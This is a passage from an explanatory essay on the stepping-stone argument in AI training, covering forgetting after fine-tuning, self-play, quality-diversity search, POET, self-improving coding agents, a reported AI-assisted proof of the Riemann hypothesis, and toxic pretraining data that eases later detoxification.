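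They prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning finds the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. GRPO itself can reach a different policy, as in the simulation where one of three correct outputs ended up with nearly all the probability.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more directly in a small experiment with images of digits. The network had to label an even digit with any even number and an odd digit with any odd number, so many ways of answering were equally correct. They worked out which of these was closest to the network's existing answers and used it as the data for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from which answers the network ends up giving after training, and a developer can get it without using rewards.

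In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) replicated the main result in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute it to on-policy data, which are answers the model generates itself as it trains. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model still caused substantial forgetting, but collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

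Part of the damage may come from copying a teacher's irrelevant habits. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple classifier that can express each answer in several styles. It proves that fitting a teacher's preferred style can cause errors on an earlier task even when every example is correct, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point causes none. The proof assumes exact gradients and a classifier that starts with no preference between styles.

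KL divergence has been a less reliable predictor of forgetting outside the digit experiment. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting there and 71% in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate relationship between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but on another, larger divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. This is weak evidence against the theory because there were only six measurements for each combination of model and task, but it counts against treating the relationship as a universal law.

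### How much language models forget

Estimates of forgetting vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models answered correctly before post-training but wrongly afterwards, and vice versa. This method detects losses that gains on other questions would offset in an average score. Harmon found low to moderate forgetting overall in base models given instruction tuning or further post-training, and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

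Some of the gap may come from how hard researchers push for gains on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) chose training settings by their effect on old abilities as well as new ones. With those settings, supervised fine-tuning was highly competitive with self-distillation, an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same performance on the new task. The newer paper didn't compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't overturn the earlier comparison, but its results suggest that some reports of severe forgetting reflect poorly chosen settings.

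Precautions that add little computation also help. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) mixed an approximation of the original training data into fine-tuning and added a mild penalty for moving away from the original model. In models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, this cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as they did without these changes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for including old data. In its simplified model, supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's share of the output to zero, but the old behaviour keeps a 10% share if 10% of the training examples are old.

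Much less is known about the largest models. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL divergence and forgetting has not been tested at frontier scale, and Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of plasticity in large language models too expensive to run.

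## When a fixed objective supplies its own intermediate steps

Large language models are also the best evidence against the stepping-stone argument. Pretraining has one fixed objective, predicting the next token. Yet a single run can give a model grammar, facts, translation and arithmetic, and some of these abilities build on others. Go programs trained by self-play also progress from random moves to superhuman play with one unchanging reward. Neither method should work if training for a fixed score always discarded the steps towards hard abilities.

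### Easy and hard cases in the same text

Suppose a model has to complete "2534 + 7261 = 9795" and each digit is one token. A model that knows only that digits come next, and gives each a probability of 1/10, has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on each of the four digits. If it learns to add the last column, its loss on that digit falls almost to zero, even though it still can't predict the other three. Adding columns is enough to solve this sum. Other sums also need carrying, but a model that can already add columns has less left to learn. As with the staircase functions, learning the simple skill lowers the loss first and makes the next skill easier to learn.

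Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a mathematical account of which skills such training teaches and when. They treat a network's knowledge as a collection of "quanta", indivisible skills or facts that it either has or lacks. They rank these by how often they help with a prediction and assume that the k-th is useful with probability

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

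where α is a positive constant. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, the network learns the skills in order of rank. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill is 25 times rarer than the first and takes 25 times as long to learn, and the hundredth takes about 630 times as long. Once the network has n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^−α. Going from 10 skills to 100 therefore cuts that remaining loss by about 60%.

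To test this, they put 500 parity problems into one training set, each using a different set of three bits from the same 100. Extra inputs indicated which problem to solve, and some problems appeared far more often than others. On each problem, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The network learned the problems roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly.

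So a network can learn many separate abilities by training on one average score. But none of the 500 problems was a step towards solving another, so the experiment can't show that early skills help with later ones. The model also implies that a network with room for only so many skills learns the most frequently useful ones, so it may never learn a skill that seldom helps prediction, even if a later goal depends on it.

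In real language, most predictions seem to draw on several skills. When Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. The assumed learning times are also uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the inverse relationship between frequency and learning time makes sense only for plain SGD. Assuming instead that learning time is proportional to rank, so that the hundredth skill takes 100 times as long as the first, seems to give predictions closer to published measurements.

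### Do simpler skills come first?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for prerequisites directly. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". They tested saved versions of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They counted a skill as learned when the model first exceeded 80% accuracy.

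The models learned the tasks in a similar order, even when trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation, with many composite tasks near the end. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three it came before both.

We would expect this order if simple skills supported later ones, but we might see it even if they didn't. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. It therefore reaches the 80% mark later on the composite task than on either step, whether or not learning the steps helped. "No earlier" also includes ties, which are likely with so few checkpoints. The agreement between models was also much weaker when Liu and colleagues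 measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold.

Experiments that change the training data are more informative. Liu and colleagues cite *Skill-It* (2023), which links one skill to another when training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. In an especially clear case, Marosi and Antal's chess models learned from the rest of the game most of what they needed to respond to check, before they received any training signal for it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites a 2025 study by Michaud and colleagues in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill with several levels.

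These results suggest that a developer who wants only the narrow skill might do worse by removing everything that seems irrelevant to it from training, since some of that material may teach the intermediate steps. The usual worry is that developers train on too much at once.

### An opponent that improves with the learner

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its reward depended only on the result of each game. A beginner playing a champion would learn almost nothing from that reward, because it would lose whatever it did. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1%. A program playing itself always faces an equal, so a slightly better move can often change the result.

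AlphaZero learns from each game in four steps:

1. A network looks at the position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to look ahead and find better moves than the network would choose on its own.
3. The program plays the moves that the search favours, for both sides.
4. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual result.

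The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Step 4 also lets the network learn from every position, although the reward arrives only at the end of the game. Positions near the end are usually easier to evaluate, and once the network evaluates them well, the search can use those evaluations to assess earlier positions. The difficulty therefore rises as learning moves back from the end of the game and as the opponents improve, without anyone having to design the sequence.

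But self-play prepares a program only for situations that arise in its own games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training these opponents took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet they won more than 97% of their games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. They also beat other strong programs without further training, and human experts could copy their strategy.

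The adversaries beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the adversaries weren't better at Go in general. So a program can keep improving against copies of itself and still have a weakness that its copies never exploit.

Later defences helped only partly. A post cited in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) announced that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Cyclic groups are rings of stones, the main pattern used in the attack. However, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against it.

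KataGo and its adversaries both trained to win at Go, but they learned different things because they met different opponents, so the reward wasn't the problem here. Self-play is strong evidence that a fixed objective can supply the steps to a high level of skill. The adversaries show that such an objective may not supply every ability it would reward in other circumstances.

### Is reward enough?

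In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed the much broader hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Course slides from McGill University use the example of a kitchen robot that tries to maximise cleanliness. To do that well in a busy family kitchen, the robot would have to recognise dirty plates, remember where things go, predict when people will cook and perhaps ask someone to move. In an empty room with one plate, the same reward would require hardly any of these abilities.

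So the hypothesis depends heavily on the environment. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert that reward is enough but offer no specific evidence. The complaint is fair, because a defender could explain any missing ability by saying the environment wasn't rich enough. Like the stepping-stone argument, the claim is testable only if its defenders make a specific prediction beforehand, in this case about which ability will emerge in which environment.

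Part of the dispute arises because "enough" can mean two things. It can mean that an agent would need all these abilities to get the highest possible reward, or that a learner that starts without them will acquire them by pursuing the reward. Parity shows that the first can be true when the second is false. A network must use every relevant bit to get a perfect score, but when there are many such bits, gradient descent makes no progress towards finding them. A rich environment helps a learner acquire the abilities only if it contains easier situations in which part of an ability already earns some reward.

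Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, dispute a different part of the claim. A scalar reward combines everything the designer cares about into one number. The related journal response, *Scalar reward is not enough*, also considers vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each aim. If a designer adds the scores for speed and safety, a fast but dangerous robot can outscore a slower, safe one. This objection would hold even if a single reward could produce every ability, because it concerns how an agent uses its abilities.

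### A famous goal, named in advance

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The proof is a good test of the claim that people can't reach ambitious goals by aiming at them, because the goal was clearly set beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

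The route did not look obvious beforehand either, so the goal was ambitious by Stanley and Lehman's definition. As Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem is one of the Millennium problems, a list of prize problems, and skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the year.

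In an earlier attempt, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but produced a new result about prime numbers, which Anthropic describes as an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the conjecture. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's own timeline starts with a "Stepanov determinant", which OpenAI also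 announced that day, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

The determinant takes its name from a method for proving a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. The method counts points by building a function that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting each repeat, so if it has a zero repeated five times at every point of interest, there are at most 20 such points. The obstacle to using this method for ordinary whole numbers was that they have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero.

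Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, then looked for a setting in the real problem where the same trick might apply. Claude took over much of the work at that point, proposing a very long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. Each lift in the chain played the role of a repeated zero. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this result seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge had wanted to work on the problem since student days and had studied the tools it might need, so the goal had shaped that expertise for years.

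This counts against the strongest version of Stanley and Lehman's claim, that the best route to greatness is to have no objective at all. It is less of a problem for the weaker version. No score exists for how close an idea is to a proof, so Alpöge and Claude had to judge which partial ideas looked promising. They also drew on a great deal of existing mathematics, much of it developed for other purposes. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a single success is weak evidence of how often aiming at a goal works.

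It is also too early to say which intermediate steps were essential. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and several independent checks confirmed it. But specialists told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't understand Alpöge's outline. Even the 265-page guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reduces the central inequality to 13 statements that it doesn't prove, although the Lean version does. Colleagues at Anthropic have since shortened the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, so many of the original steps may be unnecessary.

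### Aiming a trained model at a goal

The proof is much weaker evidence about what happens when developers train a model on an ambitious goal alone. Alpöge describes working with Claude on the hypothesis rather than training Claude on it. Claude already had broad abilities, including a command of areas of number theory in which Alpöge claims little expertise.

A network with random weights that earns a reward only when Lean accepts a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly never earn one. Even a model that got each line right 99.9% of the time would have about a 1 in 10³³ chance of writing the 76,000-line version without a mistake. A mathematician or a trained model can divide the proof into smaller statements and have Lean check each one, but Lean only checks whether a statement follows from what came before, not whether it will help complete the proof.

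People can therefore achieve a fixed goal with a system that developed its abilities through training on a much broader objective. The stepping-stone argument is still a serious objection to skipping that broad training and optimising for the final goal from the start.

### When one objective is enough

The training data or environment has to be varied enough for the necessary skills to affect the score. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new setting only if the pretraining data included enough of that setting. KataGo's weakness shows that even millions of games can leave out something important if they all come from similar players.

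Difficulty also has to rise gradually from the learner's current level. In self-play this happens automatically, and a large body of text contains both easy and hard examples. The path-star graphs lacked this range of difficulty until Frydenlund added examples with shorter paths.

The objective also has to reward partial ability. Next-token prediction does this whenever getting one more digit right lowers the loss, but a large parity problem does not. Training on varied problems can partly compensate, because a skill that doesn't improve the score on a hard problem may improve it on an easier one.

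A developer can meet these conditions without changing the objective, but still needs a source of intermediate steps. In pretraining, the steps come largely from text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as nursery rhymes, school exercises and research papers. Where no such collection exists, developers have to make one by hand or find a way to generate suitable environments automatically.

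## Methods that keep or generate intermediate steps

Some algorithms store many different solutions, including poor ones, and start new searches from them, so they don't need to identify the stepping stones in advance. A few also generate their own tasks. Most still use a score, but for a more limited purpose than choosing the single best candidate.

### MAP-Elites: keeping the best solution of each kind

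Novelty search keeps unusual behaviour whether or not it performs well. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) described MAP-Elites, which looks for solutions that are both varied and good. Researchers call this approach quality diversity.

The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

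1. It generates some random solutions, tests them and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the solution there.
3. It measures the copy's performance and features.
4. It stores the copy if the matching cell is empty or holds a worse solution, then returns to step 2.

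A tall, heavy robot that moves at 1 metre per second can stay in the grid even when short, light robots reach 5, because it competes only with other tall, heavy robots. It is also as likely as the fastest robot to become the next parent.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether an object was present on both sides of an eight-pixel image. The features were a network's connection cost and how modular it was. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm given the same number of tests. It also found better single networks, even though only the ordinary algorithm searched solely for the best one. Mouret and Clune call these data preliminary.

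The ancestors of four of the final networks had followed indirect routes through many regions of the grid. This doesn't show that the detours were necessary, but a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer. In that experiment, MAP-Elites produced a better solution for each cell than a separate search aimed at that cell alone, so solutions to other problems had helped.

Quality diversity also helps with the Picbreeder pictures that Woolley and Stanley's search mostly failed to match. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* cites a 2019 study in which adding quality diversity improved the search for known pictures. This suggests that the original search failed partly because of what it discarded, and not only because it had a target.

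MAP-Elites has to test a large number of solutions, which Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of features, so users can choose only a few, and they have to guess which ones will separate useful stepping stones from useless variety. Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring solution, so MAP-Elites discards a stepping stone if a dead end with the same features scores better.

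### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Reinforcement learning agents long played it poorly, even when researchers added a bonus for reaching new places. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020, later published in Nature) attributes this poor performance to two failures.

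One problem is called detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising place. Suppose an agent earns a bonus for visiting new places and starts between two long corridors. It explores the first half of the left corridor, using up the bonus there, and then happens to spend a long time in the right one. By the time it finishes, its network has forgotten how to get down the left corridor. The unexplored half still offers a bonus, but the agent no longer earns any on the way there.

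Derailment happens when an agent fails to get back to a place because it keeps exploring on the way. If a room is 100 correct moves away and the agent makes a random wrong move 5% of the time, it arrives in 0.6% of attempts. Reducing the random moves to 1% raises the success rate to 37%, but the agent then explores very little once it gets there.

Go-Explore avoids both by storing places in an archive and separating the return from the exploration:

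1. It picks a stored state, favouring those it has explored least. In the main Atari experiments the weight was 1/√(C + 1), where C counts earlier exploration of that state's cell. A cell with a count of 99 is therefore a tenth as likely to come up as an unexplored one.
2. It returns to that state by loading a saved copy of the game, with no exploration on the way.
3. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action so that it keeps moving in one direction.
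4. It groups similar states into cells, adds any new cell to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it finds a shorter or higher-scoring one to the same cell.

The result is a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. In a second phase, a network learns from the best routes, as it might from human demonstrations, while the game randomly repeats some of the network's actions. The trained network can cope with small disturbances.

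| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells based on shrunken screen images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells based on game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge but no saved games | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The highest Montezuma's Revenge score in the table beat the human record of 1.2 million. Scores also depended heavily on how the cells described a state. They were about 40 times higher when the cells recorded the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held than when they used shrunken images, but someone had to know to record those details.

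In the last row, a trained network had to return to each stored state by playing the game. Its scores were much lower than with saved games but still far above those of earlier algorithms, so the method doesn't depend entirely on loading saved games.

A more controlled comparison used a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found ways to do this within 20 million frames, and its second phase turned them into reliable behaviour in 198 of 200 runs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm never earned a reward in a billion frames. A version with a bonus for reaching new states earned none in two billion, although it used the same description of states as Go-Explore. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute that failure mainly to derailment, because the arm never learned to grasp the object reliably. Rewarding novelty was not enough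 here, but Go-Explore could also return to saved states, which a real robot couldn't do.

The first paper on the method, *Go-Explore* (2019), describes the stored states as stepping stones. The game's score still helps decide which route to keep and is the objective in the second phase. With shrunken images, exploration took 2 billion frames and the second phase usually took 10 billion, which together equal more than six years of continuous play.

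### POET: generating the tasks as well

MAP-Elites and Go-Explore search for stepping stones within a fixed task. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated new tasks alongside the networks that solve them. The tasks were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker.

POET stores pairs, each made up of a course and a network that is learning to cross it. It begins with flat ground and a random network, then repeats three operations:

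1. **New courses.** It alters courses whose networks already score at least 200, roughly enough to reach the end. It keeps a new course only if an existing network scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to unusual ones. When there are more than 20 courses, it drops the oldest.
2. **Training.** It improves each network on its own course using evolution strategies, the method that Ba and colleagues later applied to language models.
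3. **Transfer.** It regularly tries the other networks on each course and replaces the current one if another does better.

One POET run shows why transfer can matter. On flat ground, a walker learned to shuffle on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET then copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

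Wang and colleagues tried other methods on courses that POET had created and solved. Training a new network directly on five of these courses failed in all 25 runs. The best score was 39.6, and success required 230. The walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

They also tried a curriculum, in which an algorithm started with flat ground and raised the obstacles in small random steps towards the target course, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. This often solved the easiest group of target courses but fell well short on the harder ones. In a third comparison, POET without transfers never solved a course in the hardest category, whereas the full version did so in all three runs.

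The comparison without transfers is the most convincing because it removes just one part of the method. The other two use targets that POET had already reached, which gives POET the same kind of advantage that Picbreeder had when Woolley and Stanley chose its pictures as targets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET used on the target's direct line of ancestors, which leaves out the training on POET's unsuccessful branches. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The curriculum followed a random path, so a better-designed one might have gone further.

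On every course, the walker was rewarded for essentially the same thing, moving forward efficiently without falling. POET therefore largely keeps a fixed objective and supplies the graded difficulty it needs. POET also uses the score to decide which courses enter the collection. The designers still chose what a course could contain, so POET could never present the walker with a door or a ladder.

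*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) criticizes systems like POET for reusing whole skills and rarely breaking them into parts they can recombine. For example, POET can copy an agent that jumps well to a new course, but it has no operation for joining one network's jump to another's balance. Further training can sometimes make up for this, as it did for the standing walker, but the objection is serious for goals that require combining many separate abilities.

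### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can try to improve itself by editing that program. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

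1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Higher scores raise an agent's chances and having more children lowers them, but no agent's chance ever falls to zero.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

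After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and ways for the agent to review its own work. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now old. The models' weights never changed, so the gains came from making better use of abilities they already had.

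Runs without the archive, in which each agent built on the most recent version, did worse. Runs in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse. But the runs without an archive couldn't undo a bad change, so they don't show that low-scoring agents were useful. Showing that would require a comparison with runs that always build on the best agent so far.

This method needs no description of behaviour, because the archive accepts every working agent. Testing is the main cost, so Zhang and colleagues first tested each agent on ten tasks and ran longer tests only on the promising ones. The benchmark is still the objective, and it determines which agents are most likely to become parents.

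Selecting self-improving agents by their coding scores assumes that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, developed in 2025 at the Saudi university KAUST, is based on the observation that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Choosing a fine-tuned model for reinforcement learning by its current accuracy has the same problem.

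*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley version pools the results of an agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 50% of its tests but its clade passes only 40%, while agent B passes 45% and its clade passes 55%. If both had the same number of children, the Darwin version would favour A, but the Huxley version would favour B.

A clade with few tests might look good or bad by luck. The system therefore draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that its results make plausible, and favours the clades with high draws. The range is wide for a clade with few tests, so the system sometimes gives it another chance. The developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. In practice the system has only estimates, and it can't learn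 much about an agent's descendants until it has created and tested some.

Later systems open more of the process to change. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but lets agents rewrite that procedure too, and extends the method beyond coding. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains. By contrast, Dream-RSI, which *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes, leaves the coding agent unchanged and replays the history of earlier discoveries to improve the rules for exploring. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the work on coding agents.

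### Who judges what is interesting?

Picbreeder relied on people to recognise promising pictures and had no benchmark. If a model could do the same, a search could run without a target or human visitors. Sam Earle and colleagues tested this in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* by rebuilding the site and replacing its users with vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text.

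In each session, a model either chose a published picture to develop or started from scratch. In each of 20 generations, it selected parents from 15 pictures. It then published one result. Other copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5. Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run and six runs for each setting.

Earle and colleagues compared the results with the human archive on four measures. Recall is how closely the best match in an archive resembles each of 1,824 everyday objects. Visual coverage is how widely the pictures spread across a space where similar images lie close together, and semantic coverage is the same measure applied to short descriptions of the pictures. Tree balance is higher when the sessions branch evenly from many different pictures.

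| Who made the choices | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| One model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With its standard instructions, the model did worse than people on all four measures. Its pictures looked more like real objects than randomly chosen ones did, but they were hardly more varied. It kept choosing the same few subjects and published dozens of nearly identical foxes and fishbones. Showing it more of its history didn't reliably help. When it could see its last ten steps, several runs filled up with pictures of soda cans.

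Replacing a quarter of the model's choices with random ones raised visual coverage to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717 without reducing recall. Replacing more than a quarter made the pictures less recognisable.

Earle and colleagues also gave the model different personalities, such as one that looked for the dry red of terracotta. With 100 personalities, the model matched people on recall, and with 1,000 it slightly exceeded them on semantic coverage. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in these archives were busy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that such patterns cause errors in the models that write and compare the descriptions, which would make the archives seem richer in meaning than they are.

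Momennejad and Raileanu point to a similar weakness in novelty search, known as the noisy TV problem. An agent that seeks only novelty could watch static forever, because every frame is new. One proposed remedy is to require that discoveries also be learnable. The uninterpretable pictures suggest that using a model to judge discoveries isn't enough, because it can also classify noise as meaningful.

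The experiment leaves open whether models can judge what is interesting. There is only one human archive, so nobody knows how much a second would differ, and the measures themselves rely on models. More recent models might also do better, although in these tests the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 because it kept trying to perfect particular pictures. Each run is also expensive because the model makes up to 40,000 selections, not counting ratings.

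The system even reintroduced a score. It showed each model a sample of 100 published pictures to build on, with up to 40 of them chosen by rating. If the raters share the selectors' tastes, this will reinforce the selectors' existing preferences. Earle and colleagues suggest bringing people back, either to judge the archives or to use the system themselves under controlled conditions.

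## What this means for training AI systems to be safe

Developers also use scores to make AI systems safe, such as how often a model writes something toxic or how often it passes a test of ethical behaviour. If the stepping-stone argument applies here too, training that improves such a score could remove or fail to develop something that safe behaviour depends on, even when the score measures the right thing.

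### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes a model harder to detoxify later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse, increasing the proportion of toxic data across versions from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points.

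They then steered the models by finding directions in each model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushing the activity away from toxicity as the model wrote. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. It also shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
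|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained on some toxic text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. After weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. A developer who compared their toxicity right after pretraining would have kept the clean model, which ended up more toxic. Steering worked less well when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, but it still worked better than on the clean model.

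The advantage of training on toxic text is less consistent when steering is heavier. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the model trained on toxic text raised the loss by similar amounts. With these settings, the model trained on toxic text was far less toxic than the clean one on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Other detoxification methods also benefited from the toxic data, by varying amounts. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6.

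Li and colleagues attribute the effect to how the model represents toxicity. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other feature j

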